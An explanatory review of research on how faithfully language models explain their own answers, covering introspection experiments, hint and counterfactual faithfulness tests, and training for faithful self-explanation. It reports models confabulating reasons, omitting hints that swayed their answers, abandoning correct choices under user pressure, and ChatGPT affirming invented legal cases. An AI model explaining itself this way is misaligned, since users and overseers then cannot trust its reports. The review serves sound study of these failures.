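In July 2025, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested whether a model becomes more confident in an answer simply because it gave that answer. They asked their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and let it answer again. Sometimes they left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation, and sometimes they replaced it with "xx", which they could not have done with people because people remember what they said.

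The researchers did not ask the model for a percentage. They took the scores it gave to the two options, x₁ and x₂, and converted them into a probability:

confidence in option 1 = exp(x₁/τ) / [exp(x₁/τ) + exp(x₂/τ)]

The constant τ corrects for overconfidence in the raw scores. Its value, 3.3, gave the best match between confidence and accuracy on a separate run of questions. If one option scores 3.3 points higher than the other, the uncorrected formula (τ = 1) gives it a confidence of 96%, and the corrected one gives it 73%.

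The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer was on average 0.21 too high. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

When its earlier answer was hidden, the model answered the question afresh, with some randomness, so some of the changes were not changes of mind in the ordinary sense. But seeing its answer gave it no new information about the city, so the added confidence had no basis. When the researchers gave it an easy question about even numbers and replaced its right answer with the wrong one, it corrected the mistake in 74.5% of cases, so it was not just copying what was on the page.

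The effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It then departed from the first answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is odd, because only another model's answer could have been useful evidence. Kumaran and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of a drive for self-consistency, similar to people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen. A more modest reading is that models learn this from human text, in which people usually stand by what they have said.

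The model overreacted to criticism, though. If it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule says its confidence should fall to 0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70), or about 63%. With its first answer hidden, the model's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. When the adviser agreed, its confidence rose by about the right amount.

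Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. All of these models are now old, and the questions in the main experiment had only two options. But in an ordinary conversation, a model can always see its answer when the user asks how sure it is. The experiment did not test whether seeing the answer also raises the model's stated confidence. If it does, the user would do better to start a new conversation and ask about the answer without saying where it came from.

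## What a model draws on when it explains an answer afterwards

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is much like asking a student in an interview why they marked a particular box. Both will nearly always give a reason, but the model draws on different material, so its reasons can be wrong in different ways.

### From the question to the explanation

Suppose a user types the runner question, the model replies "Second", and the user asks, "How did you get that?" Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. From the activations at the last token, the model calculates a score for every possible next token. The program then either picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random, using probabilities computed from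 the scores. It adds this token to the text and repeats the process.

The model produces "Second" and then every word of its explanation in this way. When it starts to explain, the text consists of the question, the answer and the request to explain, and the explanation continues that text.

Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that in a standard model whose parameters no longer change, the tokens processed so far completely determine its internal state. When the user asks for an explanation, the model can therefore use the visible words and the activations computed over them. These include the activations just before "Second" that produced the answer, because the calculation for a new token can draw on activations at earlier ones. But the model keeps no separate record of how it chose the answer. If the sampling rule drew "Second" at random when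 "First" also had a fair chance, the word itself is the only trace of the draw.

People can remember things they didn't write down, such as a false start or a mental picture of the runners. A model's earlier activations are the closest thing it has to such a memory, and how much of them it can put into words is an open question. The model always has the item and its answer in its context, so it can redo the problem when it explains the answer, as could the students whom Russo and colleagues showed the original problem. The text of the explanation doesn't show whether the model did this.

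### When the earlier reasoning is gone

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. The software that runs the conversation may keep this reasoning in the text or remove it before the user asks the next question. If the software has removed it, the model's state is the same as if it had never written the reasoning.

Suppose a model works out 17 times 45 by writing that 7 times 45 is 315, 10 times 45 is 450, and the sum is 765. The software keeps only "765". When the user asks how it got there, the model may reply that it took 20 times 45, which is 900, and subtracted 135. The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't the calculation the model wrote out. A student who had lost their rough work might remember some of it, whereas the model has only the question and the answer to work from.

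The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues showed that hiding even a short first answer can change what a model says next. A user who wants to know how a model reached an answer is therefore better off reading the original reasoning, if available, than asking for a new account.

### A secret choice that did not exist

Shkolnikov tested what a model can report about a choice it never wrote down. He used two models whose internal scores anyone can inspect, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model saw ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The testing software then filled in "DONE" itself, so the text and the model's state were exactly the same in every run.

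Later, the software prompted the model to name the option it had chosen. The answers were spread across the ten options. If the model had already settled on an option, that option would have been the same in every run, because the runs were identical until the final answer.

For comparison, Shkolnikov added a sentence to the instructions: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." Both models then gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When he asked for the value listed under that option instead of its number, both gave the right value in all 160 cases. In another variant, he let the model pick an option at random and put the pick into the conversation. Later answers matched that pick about 99% of the time.

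Once the text contained a choice, the models gave a reason for it, even when a random draw had made the choice. When the instructions also supplied a reason, that 8 is an even number, the models gave that reason.

Part of this result needs no experiment, because identical text must produce identical states. The experiment also showed that the state did not lean strongly towards any one option, and that the models reliably kept a choice once they had one. The test used a single list of options and a single target, so other lists might give somewhat different percentages. The models also could not reason before replying "DONE". A model that wrote "8" in its private reasoning would have a choice to report for as long as the software kept that reasoning in the text.

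Shkolnikov criticises a study by Luo and colleagues, who repeatedly asked models which secret concept they had selected and interpreted the changing answers as drifting beliefs. In his own test, answers to repeated questions also changed when no choice had been written down, but hardly changed when one had. Similarly, if a user asks a model whether "first" occurred to it before it answered "second", a yes may be new text about an event that never took place.

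### How far the human methods carry over

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, resembles a concurrent report. An explanation it writes after answering resembles a retrospective report, and follow-up questions resemble probes.

| Report from a person | Closest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent report | Chain of thought | The model's answer can depend on the text it writes |
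| Retrospective report | Post-answer explanation | The model has no memory apart from the text and the activations computed over it |
| Reply to a probe | Reply to a follow-up question | Researchers can return the model to the same state and ask something else |

The match is weakest for the chain of thought. A student who mutters "three hundred and fifteen" while thinking aloud would have used the number even without saying it. When a model writes "7 × 45 = 315", the number becomes part of the text from which it calculates the rest. If someone changed the 315 to 325 before the model continued, the answer might well come out as 775. Researchers use such edits to test how far an answer depends on the written steps.

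A chain of thought is therefore more like rough work on paper than like talking. Reactivity is a fault in an interview, but users often ask a model to reason step by step because they hope this will improve its answers. The written steps may still leave out some of what affected the answer, because the model's layers also do a lot of calculation between one token and the next.

A request for an explanation cannot affect an answer the model has already given. This is an advantage over retrospective reports from students, who may work differently if they expect to have to report. The advantage disappears when the user asks for an answer and an explanation in the same message. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, notes that each request can then affect the other, and that the answer may even be more coherent.

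Probing a model is also easier in some ways. With a student, one probe can influence the answer to the next. Shkolnikov's software prevented this by saving the model's state and starting each question from a fresh copy. Researchers can also ask the same question from the same state hundreds of times. If the reasons vary between replies, at most some of them can correctly describe how the model reached its answer. Consistent reasons could still be wrong, because a model may repeat the standard explanation every time.

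### Two routes to 95

A model tends to give a standard explanation when asked how it did arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic traced the activity inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then followed how these features influenced one another and the answer.

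The model used two routes in parallel. One used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

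The model's explanation matches how schools teach addition, and it is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no sign that it had carried a 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed during training without anyone writing it down.

Someone who had never seen the model could have given the same explanation, so the model's account fails the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people's accounts of themselves. A student who recites the carrying method at least learned to add by that rule, but the model's explanation has no such link to how it adds. The example is one small sum in an old model, and the tracing method gives only a partial picture of what happens inside. Still, it's a clear case of a fluent and sensible explanation that describes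 the wrong process.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar argues that we should expect such failures, because an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". A true explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or activations that produced the answer. An explanation can reflect this information only if the model can draw on it while writing. He calls these explanations "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are meant to explain. He considers even "rationalisation" too generous, since it implies that the model has reflected on what it did.

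He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a legal brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether one was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. In cognitive interview terms, the lawyers had probed the model and treated its reply as independent evidence, although the reply came from the same source as the invented case.

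Sarkar thinks these texts can still be useful. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly wants to know what the formula does, and the model can often explain this well without any insight into how it produced it. He also points out that people rarely mention the workings of their brains when they explain themselves. He recommends that a chatbot asked to explain itself say that it cannot, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

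Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves is weakest in its conditional premise. When a model explains its answer, it runs again, but over a text that includes the point where it answered, and it has access to the activations from that point. It might be unable to use them, or it might use them a little. Whether Sarkar is right depends on which is true, and researchers have since begun to test this.

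### Detecting a planted concept

Earlier studies found that models have some ability to predict their own behaviour and recognise their own outputs. Most did not examine the models' activations, so they could not show whether a model's statements about itself depended on its internal state. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set stricter conditions. A statement must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different statement. A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model" meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, since it may have learned the phrase in training. The state must also influence the statement inside the model, because the model could otherwise draw conclusions from its own earlier output, as any onlooker could.

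A fourth condition is that the model must register internally that it is in this state before it describes it. Otherwise, a model pushed towards the word "love" could begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having recognised its state. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence on this point.

To test the other conditions, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about a certain word and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference was a pattern that stood for the word. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the most favourable layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. With nothing injected, none of the models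 in public use claimed to notice anything in 100 trials. The model also reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its output, so it cannot have inferred this from its own text.

The success rate was much lower when Lindsey did not explain the set-up and asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Its replies suggested awareness of the injected concept in 2 of 50 trials. Most users ask for explanations without any such preparation.

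Two later studies of models with published parameters support part of the finding. Macar, summarising work with Li Yang and others, reports that models detect injected concepts at modest rates and with no false alarms. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, lack this ability, but it appears when developers train them further to act as assistants. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, however, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that their models could often tell that something was wrong but could not reliably identify what. When the models guessed, they tended to name common, concrete things. Similarly, an interviewer would learn little about how someone solved the runner question if that person could say only that something odd had happened while they were solving it.

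### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick that Johansson and colleagues played on people. A model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model typically said it was an accident. It did better than most people did in the card trick, though an unrelated word is much easier to spot than a swapped photograph.

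A model could pass this test by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply. To test whether it also used its earlier activations, Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, without changing the text. The model then said more often that it had meant the word. Adding the pattern only at the later question had no similar effect. The model's answer about its intention therefore depended partly on its state before it replied, which Sarkar's argument does not allow for.

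When the model accepted the word, it made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind, though in that example it then said the reason was strange. It did not mention the real cause, which was the researcher's tampering. So the earlier activations helped the model judge whether a word was its own, but not explain where the word came from. Nisbett and Wilson made much the same distinction for people.

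### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a limit on what models can report, like the one short-term memory sets for people. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they asked which internal patterns a model could talk about, even if it isn't about to do so.

Their method measures how a small change in the activations h at one layer and token t changes the activations in the final layer, both there and at every later token t′. They average this over a thousand texts:

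J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

The averaging matters because, in a single text, a pattern might lead to a particular word by coincidence. Applying J to the model's activations gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations that a few such words can account for.

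When they told the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the list just before the model said it. They then swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model said "Rugby". This fits Shkolnikov's result, because a model can lean towards an option before it names one, and the same text will always produce the same lean.

That experiment does not show that the J-space has a special role, since any pattern that stood for rugby might have worked as well. To test this, the researchers split their patterns for concepts into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of the typical pattern's variance, and the rest, then scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the J-space part brought the replacement word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%, and that effect disappeared when the researchers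 stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

A model can therefore hold a great deal of information about a concept in a form that it cannot easily report, though it can also silently hold a few things that it could report. When the researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only about the painting, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lists from successive layers. The nine is an intermediate result, like the 315 in a person's mental multiplication.

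The boundary isn't sharp, and the method would miss some concepts because each of its patterns stands for a single token. It also finds patterns by their effect on what the model says, so some link with verbal reports is built in. The comparison between 59% and 5% is stronger evidence because both parts came from the same concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the next word, it gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lists while it read the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear. The model took account of the grammar in both cases, but the grammatical term became available only when the question required it.

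If a user asks the model why it chose a particular adjective, it might answer that the sentence needed an adjective. This would be true, and the model would have used that fact in choosing the word. But it might have produced the label "adjective" only when asked, just as a student might think of a reason for splitting 24 into 20 and 4 only when asked for one. In the addition example, the model's explanation was both new and wrong. It was worded no less confidently, so the user would need other evidence to tell a correct explanation from a wrong one.

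## Tests of whether a model's explanation matches its answer

Few people who use a language model can inspect its activations, so most tests of its explanations involve changing the question or the conversation and checking whether the explanation fits what happens to the answer. These tests measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what produced the answer. Faithfulness is the counterpart of veridicality in people's reports.

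*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the text of the explanation, as when changing a number in a written-out multiplication changes the final product. The answer can depend on that text only if the explanation comes first, so researchers can test an explanation written after the answer only for explanatory faithfulness.

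### Hints that change the answer

One way to test an explanation is to add something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a remark such as "I think the answer is (A)" could change a model's answer, and that the model's written reasoning often didn't mention the remark. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) note in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* that later studies suggest reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mention such influences more often than other models but still omit some.

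The test works only on models that follow the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that newer models do so less and less often, which leaves few answers to examine. They cite Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as admitting an influence. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a test of reasoning models, three other models judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. A model that mentioned the hint only to question it or check it independently did not count as faithful. This rule denies credit for a passing mention, but it is hard on a model that wrote, in effect, "The user suggests B; I worked it out and B is right." The judges also saw at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought,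 so they could miss an admission in the rest.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a version in which the researchers inserted an instruction into the model's own reasoning. The instruction was to leave out something that would normally belong in the answer, such as Einstein, and it included a reason. Some reasons were mild, such as pseudo-scientific groups having co-opted his name, while others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The reasons affected what the models wrote, but the models tended not to disclose them. This comes close to asking a student about rough work that someone else has altered. The models may not have treated the planted reason as their own, since the models in Lindsey's experiment usually disowned a planted word.

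These three tests are mainly about what models do with written reasoning. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tested explanations that models wrote after answering. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late. The explanation should mention the secrecy if the answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

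Earlier versions of the test counted only the answers that changed, so a model could get a perfect score by mentioning every word in the question. Cheah and colleagues also count the answers that stayed the same.

| | Explanation mentions the hint | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The hint changed the answer | 10 | 40 |
| The hint did not change the answer | 5 | 45 |

*Invented illustration.*

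If the four cells are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation between influence and mention is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The score here is (450 − 200) / 1,785, or 0.14. A perfectly faithful model would score 1, and one that always or never mentioned the hint would score 0. Before training, the two models that Cheah and colleagues tested, the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, scored close to 0. They rarely mentioned hints about what a user believed, even when those hints had changed their answers.

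The researchers may have undercounted mentions, because their software looked for forms of the inserted word and would miss an explanation that said Jordan had acted "behind everyone's back". Both models are also small, and a larger one might do better. A planted hint also tests only for the influence the researcher thought of planting.

### Telling a model it chose the other answer

Wu ran a version of the card trick on both people and models. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better reply in each pair and gave their reasons. The next message wrongly congratulated the model on choosing the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation, so the model could have checked it.

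Nine of the models went along with the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. Only about five replies separate the two groups, since 1.5% of 200 trials is three replies and 4.1% is about eight. Another model classified each reply as accepting the statement or objecting to it. A second model agreed with 95.8% of these classifications, so errors could change a model's count by a few replies in either direction.

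When a model accepted the swap, its new reasons could contradict its old ones. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 had called reply A unhelpful and repetitive, but after the message said that it had preferred A, it praised A for being focused and clear. This was the only one of 100 trials in which it did not object.

Wu then had the models give only the letter of their choice in the first round, without reasons. Only four of the fifteen models accepted the false statement significantly more often after this change. One changed in the opposite direction, and six still objected nearly every time. Wu's abstract describes the effect as a surge from almost no errors to more than 50%, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5% to 51.7%) but not of most of the models.

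| What the model had written | What the next message said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice and reasons | It had preferred the other reply | Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, six in 4.1% to 33.0% |
| Only the letter of its choice | It had preferred the other reply | Acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one |
| Its choice and reasons | The user thought the other reply was much better and the model should reconsider | Half of the models gave in more than 91% of the time |

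*Results from Wu; the last row covers thirteen models, because a programming error spoiled that condition for two.*

Wu concludes that some models object only because they can match the message against their earlier text, while others reread the two replies. Neither method requires the model to remember how it chose. Similarly, a student can look at their answer sheet and say, "No, I ticked B," without remembering why they chose it.

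Accepting the false statement is just as hard to interpret. The letter was still in the conversation, so a model that went along with the message contradicted text it could read. This looks more like the behavior of the people in the experiment by Conrad, Davis and colleagues who confirmed whatever the interviewer suggested than like forgetting. The last row of the table supports this reading, since most models that had correctly defended their choice against a calmly stated mistake gave it up when the user disagreed.

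Wu also reports that models accepted the swap more often when their first preference was weak. This would match what one expects of people if "weak" meant that the model was unsure, but Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against a human annotator's choice. The models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation might be useful even if nobody has planted anything. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should be able to guess its answer for a similar but younger patient. Mayne and colleagues built a test from this idea and ran it on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

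The study used seven sets of questions with two possible answers. Six asked for predictions about people, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon leave a job, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas. Each question was paired with a closely similar case from the same data, which differed in at most two features in the six sets about people. Five other models, the predictors, saw the first question and the tested model's answer, then guessed how it would answer the second question, once without its explanation and once with it.

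The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation brings about:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations removed 34.7% of the predictors' mistakes (9.55 of 27.5 percentage points).

| Tested model | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
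|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

*Five of the 18 models tested by Mayne and colleagues.*

Across all 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Among the Qwen models it rose with size, but the large commercial models did no better than Gemma 3 27B. In early experiments, explanations that models gave with higher stated confidence tended to help the predictors more.

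Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The name is a little strong, because the predictors might all have guessed wrongly without the explanation too.

One of these cases closely resembles the stockings experiment. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight ahead and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Its two choices fit a preference for saving women much better than the principle it gave. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

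Models did not generally seem to hide the influence of sensitive features. When they predicted people's income, their explanations were no more likely to mislead if the second case differed in race, sex or age. They were more likely to mislead if it differed in education, by about 60% in the detailed results and about 40% in the main text. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble putting into words how they weigh the features that matter. The moral dilemmas were still the hardest set, with an average gain of only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. On these dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model's explanations made the predictions less accurate.

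### What another model could have said

Mayne and colleagues used a version of Nisbett and Wilson's onlooker test. They replaced a model's explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
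| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

*Normalised gain for the top three models of each family, from Mayne and colleagues.*

Every model family did better with its own explanations, and the difference is statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The models could get part of the advantage from reading their own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models have none and still had a small one.

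The table also shows that this knowledge is small compared with what an outsider can supply. A model that knew only the question and the answer could provide about nine tenths of the gain. Most of what makes these explanations useful is therefore general knowledge, for example about heart disease and the reasons people usually give for a diagnosis. The result was similar for the job applicant's intelligence, where the onlookers did as well as the readers.

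Some of the gain also comes from the predictors' weaknesses. Without an explanation, the three weakest predictors expected a changed answer in 30% to 39% of the cases where it had stayed the same. An explanation roughly halved these errors. The two strongest predictors made fewer of them to begin with and gained only about five percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A knowledgeable reader may therefore learn less from a model's explanation than the average gain suggests.

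An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still describe the wrong process. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would let anyone predict its answers to other easy sums, because the school method and the model's own method give the same results. The prediction test can catch a false explanation only on questions where the stated process and the true one lead to different answers. Swapping the men and women in the moral dilemma happened to produce such a question.

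### Explaining before or after the answer

The timing of a report matters a great deal in people, because they forget steps within seconds. Researchers can compare the two kinds of report in a model by having it explain either before or after it answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes both procedures for questions about images. In one, the model must reply with only one of the options. A second message then asks why it gave that answer and tells it to mention only objects that were relevant to its decision. In the other, the model is asked for an explanation before it answers.

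The wording of the second message limits what the explanation can contain. If a model had favoured an option for its place in the list, an explanation that mentioned only objects could not include that reason. An interviewer who asks a student "Which part of the diagram did you use?" limits the student's answer in the same way.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compares explanations written before and after the answer across many models, and finds that explaining first didn't improve faithfulness. It suggests that the models didn't need to reason in advance to do these tasks. One task was to say which of two sentences goes against common sense, such as "When you close a door, it can be walked through." Qwen 2.5 72B gave one answer a probability of 100% and explained that a closed door blocks the entrance. The order could hardly have mattered here, just as it would hardly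 matter for an adult adding 3 and 4.

The result might differ for long calculations, where the model relies heavily on the steps it writes out. Mayne and colleagues offer some evidence on this from the Qwen 3 models, whose full chain of thought researchers can read. They gave the predictors either the chain of thought or the explanation in the model's final reply, and the final explanations were consistently more helpful.

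This is the opposite of what one would expect from experiments on people, in which thinking aloud usually gives the fuller record. The chains of thought were fuller too, averaging 722 words compared with 135 for the explanations, but the predictors probably found it harder to pick out what mattered in them. Only the explanations were written in response to a request to name the important features. Someone who had to predict a student's next answer might also prefer a clear summary to a transcript full of self-corrections.

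However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because a model that writes an explanation after its chain of thought can read that chain of thought, which gives it something like a complete recording of its own thinking aloud. The researchers also varied at random whether the answer or the explanation came first in the final reply. These results favour the short explanation for predicting what the model will do, but the chain of thought remains the better place to look for the step where it went wrong, because the short explanation may leave that step out.

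Mayne and colleagues found that more reasoning beforehand made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations slightly more faithful, but did not measurably change the faithfulness of GPT-5.2's.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models' explanations leave out what influenced their answers, developers might train the models to include it. But nobody has a set of true explanations to train on, and a word that influences one model's answer may not influence another's.

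Doi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the influence of single words. They gave a model a sentence such as "I hate waking up early" and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. They then blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the model's probability for its answer fell. They used the word with the largest effect, here "hate", as the reference answer to the question of which word had mattered most.

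They trained two older models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, on 50,000 such examples at a time. The models learned to explain their answers in one of three styles: naming the most important word, blanking it out, or rewriting the sentence so that the answer would change. An explanation counted as faithful if editing the sentence to match it changed the model's answer.

| Style of explanation | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
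|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blanking out the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Rewriting the sentence | 30.3% | 59.5% |

*One-word explanations by the 13-billion-parameter model on sentiment questions, from Doi and colleagues.*

The low figures partly reflect how hard the test is. Even the examples the researchers constructed for training passed it only 30% to 44% of the time with this model, because removing one word often doesn't change the answer.

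Training in one style also improved the others. A model trained to name the important word became better at blanking it out or replacing it. The gains carried over less well to new subjects. After training on sentiment, the model that named words improved by 7.2 percentage points on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 on sorting news by topic. Gains in the other two styles did not reliably carry over. Explanations consisting of several words also improved most consistently in the naming style.

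Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for explanations that mentioned an inserted word or hint if it had changed the answer and left it out if it had not. For the kind of hint used in training, the correlation between a hint's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66. The improvement also held on question sets the models had not trained on, where the highest correlation was 0.69.

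Gains rarely carried over from one kind of hint to another. Llama 3.1 trained on random words such as "secretly" did reach a correlation of 0.178 on hints about a user's opinion. Qwen 3 did not show this effect, and training on users' opinions did not help either model with random words. A developer who trains a model to report that a teacher's suggestion influenced its answer therefore can't assume it will also report favouring the last option in a list.

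For comparison, Cheah and colleagues used a simpler method to train some models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but when asked to explain their answers, they often gave generic replies or said that the word had made no difference. This suggests that recognizing an influence and mentioning it are separate skills, so a direct question can draw out something that an open request for an explanation doesn't.

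The exact figures may be unreliable. The article's text gives the same two correlations on users' opinions, 0.664 and 0.607, for both training methods, which is unlikely to be right. Before training, the researchers labelled which hints had changed the models' answers, and they did not update these labels as the models changed. The trained models' answers may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. The models also learned to write shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention something irrelevant but give the reader less information.

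### The objection that the tests do not fit

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of their own answers. Researchers developed many of these tests for simpler systems, assuming that a system makes the same decision on similar inputs only if it reasons in the same way.

Language models break this assumption in several ways. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance rather than the planted hint. Models are also sensitive to details that people would ignore, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may answer from general knowledge without using the part of the question that the researcher removed, or react to the edited text because it looks strange. Some models still give the same sentiment after researchers remove every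 emotional word.

The last point is a problem for tests that delete words. Suppose a model labels "I hate this awful weather" negative, and its explanation is that the word "hate" mattered. Deleting "hate" leaves "awful", so the answer stays negative and the test counts the explanation as false. But "hate" may have contributed as much as stated. Similarly, a student could have two good reasons for an answer and would have given the same answer with only one of them.

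A model's sensitivity to small details seems to be less of a problem for tests that plant an influence. If a comma changes the answer, the comma is one of the causes, and an explanation that mentions only the sentence's meaning is incomplete. But the researcher has to repeat each question often enough to tell the comma's effect from chance.

The prediction test largely avoids the objection. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss such tests because they think the tests rest on the same ideas of faithfulness and plausibility, but several checks by Mayne and colleagues are directly relevant to their complaints. To measure the effect of chance, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions many times and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the most likely answer. This predictor would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma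 3 27B. The measured gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall had causes other than chance.

They also tried three versions of the instructions, which addressed the model as a general assistant, a professional or a specialist, and the gain stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. The related questions about people came from existing datasets, so the models weren't reacting to strangely edited text. But the researchers tried the different instructions on only one model and three sets of questions. They also changed only the role, so these checks don't show how a change such as a missing comma would affect the gain.

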